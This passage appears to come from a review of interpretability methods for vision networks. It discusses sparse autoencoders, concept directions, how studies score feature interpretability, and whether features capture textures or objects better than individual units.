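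Here B<sub>k</sub>(x) is 1 where channel k exceeds its threshold on image x and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w<sub>k</sub> are the same for every image of a concept, so the result is less likely to arise by chance than with the vectors that Mikriukov and colleagues fitted to each image separately.

Fong and Vedaldi found that it usually takes several filters to encode a concept, and that a single filter often helps to encode several concepts. Their method can treat texture and object labels alike and can find both "dog" and "dotted" in the same image, but it finds only concepts on a predefined list.

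### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a list of concepts, and it allows several to be active at one position. It is a small network trained on the activations of another. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, writes its two steps as

z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> z + b<sub>dec</sub>

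where x is the list of channel activations at one position. The first step turns x into a longer list z, whose entries are called features, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second step tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of W<sub>dec</sub>. Training minimises

loss = MSE(x̂, x) + λ mean(|z|)

The first term is the average squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in z, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each x from few features.

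The two-unit example shows how this penalty can lead the autoencoder to the right directions. If every feature's direction has length 1, rebuilding a dog image, (1, 1), from features along the units' own axes takes an activity of 1 from each, for a total of 2. A single feature along the diagonal needs only 1.41. For a dog on a dotted blanket, (2, 0), the two diagonal features need a total of 2.83, while a single feature along the first unit's axis needs only 2. On average, the diagonal features, one for dogs and one for dots, need less activity as long as fewer than about 41 per cent of the images with dogs or dots contain both.

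But an autoencoder usually has room for more features. If it adds a third one along (1, 0), it can rebuild the dog on the blanket with a total activation of 2 instead of 2.83. That feature represents dogs and dots together, even though the network treats them separately. Some of a sparse autoencoder's features may therefore be mixed because it has learned which things tend to occur together in its training images.

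### Results from convolutional networks

Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders comes from language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Transformers use attention to exchange information between positions, while R-CNN slides filters over an image, so results from transformers may not hold for R-CNN.

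In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues found the cat-and-car unit. The autoencoders split some mixed units into purer features. They also found detectors for curves at orientations that no single unit seemed to cover. This is direct evidence that features in a convolutional network can capture things that single units do not. But curves are much simpler than dog faces, and we can infer little from this result about a layer as late as R-CNN's fifth.

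Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to recognise 70 families of aircraft, then used an autoencoder with 8192 features to study the network's last stage, which has 768 channels at 49 positions. Sharma ranked the features by the strength of their 50 highest activations, examined the top 100, and chose eight that were easy to interpret and differed from one another.

Several of the eight features matched parts of aircraft, such as the struts between the wings of biplanes. Others still had mixed responses. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines, and only on the Boeing 737, so it might represent the 737 rather than landing gear. Two more responded to fuselage windows, one on business jets and the other on airliners. Like the unit that Bau and colleagues could label "windows" or "chequered", these may respond to a repeating pattern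 rather than a part.

The autoencoder reproduced 99.8 per cent of the variance in the activations, but this is weak evidence that its features are meaningful. An autoencoder that copied the positive and negative parts of every channel into separate features would reproduce all of the variance with 1536 features, and each feature would be as mixed as the channel it copied. The hand-picked examples can't supply the missing evidence, because Sharma did not compare them with equally carefully chosen examples from the 768 channels.

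### Are features easier to interpret than units?

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence inconclusive, citing three studies that found features more interpretable than units and five that found features fragile or unstable. The three favourable studies, by their own descriptions, examined models of language or proteins, not images.

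They then tested features from three vision transformers, using three kinds of autoencoder and three sets of photographs. For each feature, they divided the images that activated it most into a 4×4 grid, and a model wrote a caption for every square. A language model read the captions and the feature's activations, proposed what the feature responds to, and used this explanation to predict the activations on new images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one 0.

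Average scores in the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder reproduced at least 89 per cent of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that are easy to explain. As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions for one combination, and its score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the explanations do capture something about what the features respond to. Other common measures of interpretability did not agree with this score or with one another.

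The captions may have lowered the scores of some features more than others. Chiaburu and colleagues prompted the captioning model to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. A square with part of a dog's face might become "brown fur with a dark round shape", which would match a feature for fur or dots better than one for dogs. The scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing texture features with object features. In a study with 16 people, their scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's, which gives the method some support. But the study covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

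Low scores also don't show that features are worse than units, because units might score even lower. A fair test would use the same procedure to score equal numbers of features, units and random directions, because an autoencoder with 8192 features has many more chances than a layer of 768 channels to produce a few that look convincing.

Another useful baseline is a network with random weights. Autoencoders trained on language transformers with random weights also produce features that seem interpretable, and the usual summary scores often can't show whether a feature comes from learned computation, though some features of trained transformers clearly do. A high average score for a vision network is therefore not enough unless it is compared with the score for an untrained copy.

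Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, offer better evidence for individual features by changing them in two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. They altered one feature, rebuilt the activations, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that its errors would not affect the comparison. Suppressing a feature for sand or grass changed how the model labelled those areas but not the rest of the scene. This shows that a feature can have a specific effect on the output, as ablation shows for units.

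They also tested features on images that were close to a concept but not examples of it. A "Brazil" feature in CLIP responded to the Brazilian flag and to pavement patterns from Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature in DINOv2 also responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly were of lamps. Someone who had tested it only on pictures of Brazil would have given it the wrong name, so features need the same checks as units.

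One direction may not be enough for a concept either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single ReLU autoencoder feature can separate a concept from everything else only if one flat boundary can divide them, so a concept surrounded by others needs several features. They tested ten kinds of photograph and five ratings of written reviews, and 13 of these 15 concepts were easiest to pick out with a combination of ReLU features. For the tench, a fish, the F1 score rose from 0.45 with one feature to 0.77 with five. A different type of autoencoder, which keeps only the few strongest features at a time, often needed only one, so how distributed a concept appears depends partly on the type of autoencoder.

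### Texture features and object features

These studies give little evidence about the balance between textures and objects. Stevens and colleagues show features for visual patterns alongside features for semantic content, and the sand and grass features respond to surfaces that could be called either textures or objects. To count each kind, Network Dissection could label every feature from its activation map, as it does for units. It would still assign texture labels too easily. The image pairs from *Shape or Texture* would be a useful second test, since they don't depend on outlines.

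Training a sparse autoencoder on R-CNN's fifth layer would also be a new way to study the dog-and-dots unit. If a single feature for dark spots accounted for most of the unit's activity on both dogs and dots, that would support the idea that it responds to both for the same reason. Separate features for dogs and dots would be harder to interpret. Autoencoders with many features tend to split one pattern into several narrower ones, so "spots on a dog's face" and "spots on cloth" could both reflect a single preference for spots. Painting out the dog's eyes and nose would still be a more direct test.
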